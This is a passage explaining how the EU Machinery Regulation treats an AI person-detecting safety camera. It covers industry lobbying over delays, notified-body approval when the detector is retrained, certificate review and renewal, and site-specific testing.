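In 2025, four European industry associations, for construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials handling, asked the Commission to postpone the rules on AI and cybersecurity. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* summarises their case. They argued that the meaning of the two self-evolving categories was still unsettled, so companies couldn't confidently choose a safety architecture or design their software. They wanted the AI rules to wait until at least 24 months after the official guide had explained them. If the guide came out at the end of 2026, the rules would have been delayed until at least the end of 2028.

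The complaint about uncertainty was fair. According to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Machinery Experts Group Meeting 07 November 2025* (2025), the guide's subgroup on AI had 41 members and planned to have draft texts by 12 January 2026. But the subgroup still hadn't agreed on a text by April.

The European Trade Union Confederation opposed any delay, arguing that machines with AI in a safety function are rightly classed as high-risk and that postponing their outside assessment would create more uncertainty and more unsafe machines. For the example camera, the unions have the better argument. A missing standard makes a detector harder to judge, but a maker assessing its own detector would face the same difficulty and have a stronger interest in passing it.

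In March 2026 the associations published a new version and, without giving a reason, dropped their request to delay the AI rules. They still asked to move the cybersecurity requirements to 11 December 2027, when the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will apply in full, and put the cost of compliance at more than a million euros for each platform design. At the April meeting, the European Commission replied that it foresaw no delay at present and was giving priority to the standards for those requirements. An industry representative still suggested preparing a "Plan B".

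### When retraining reopens the certificate

Under type-examination, the maker must tell the notified body about all modifications that may affect the camera's compliance or the conditions of its certificate. The body must approve each one in an addition to the certificate. Retraining the detector would almost certainly need this approval, since the new version might miss people whom the old one detected. Simplifying the network to run on a cheaper chip would need it for the same reason, even if the maker used no new images. A new housing colour normally wouldn't.

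A maker that retrained every six months would need nine additions to a five-year certificate. The regulation has no procedure for approving a series of future versions in advance. But the maker and the notified body could agree at the start on how to test each version, for instance on stored recordings and on new ones that the developers have never had. The body could then handle each addition quickly, but it would still have to decide on each one.

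Suppose reports from factories show that the camera misses workers wearing a new type of welding mask. The maker must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the product and inform the authorities, but it can't send out a retrained detector until that version is approved. In the meantime, it could tell customers to stop using the camera as their only protection and to put a light barrier in front of the robot. A maker should plan a fallback like this before it sells the first camera.

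A notified body can also review a certificate when the camera hasn't changed. It has to follow the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge calls for further investigation. Findings like those from the American tests, in which reflective strips kept some cars from braking for a dummy, could prompt an investigation. If the body concludes that the certificate is no longer valid, it must withdraw the certificate, and the maker has to stop selling the camera.

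The maker has to apply for renewal between twelve and six months before the certificate expires. If neither the product nor the state of the art has changed, the notified body renews the certificate without new tests. The state of the art for trained detectors seems unlikely to go five years without a relevant change.

An employer might also want to retrain the detector on images of its own workers. If this counts as a substantial modification, the employer could legally become a manufacturer. To count, the change must be one the maker hadn't planned, and it must raise the risk enough to require, for example, a new protective device connected to the safety controls. The employer would have to test the retrained detector to find out whether the risk had risen, and few factories could do that properly. A maker can avoid the problem by locking the detector's parameters.

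### A certified camera in an untested factory

A type-examination certificate applies to every camera of the approved type, wherever a customer installs it. This works well for a light curtain, because it responds to an arm in much the same way in any factory. But a camera's trained detector may perform differently in a factory with different lighting or uniforms.

The notified body can deal with some of this by attaching conditions to the certificate. For the example camera, it might require a mounting height between 3 and 4 m, a minimum brightness on the floor and workwear from a tested list. The integrator would have to show in the cell's risk assessment that the site meets those conditions. A condition such as "no large boxes" would rule out the example cell, where the worker carries a part to the turntable every two minutes, but that would be clear before anyone bought the camera.

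The regulation also requires makers to design products so that users can test the safety functions where applicable, and to describe any special test procedures. A camera maker could supply a test to run at each new site, in which workers approach the robot in their usual clothes, carrying the parts they usually handle, while a laser scanner protects them. A full shift of 240 approaches without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than about 1.2% of approaches at that site. That result would fall far short of demonstrating PL d, but the test could reveal a badly mounted camera or a uniform the detector often fails to recognise.

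The test is worth repeating whenever the employer changes the lighting, the workwear or the way parts reach the turntable. The notified body may never hear of such a change, because only the maker has to report modifications, and only those made to the camera.
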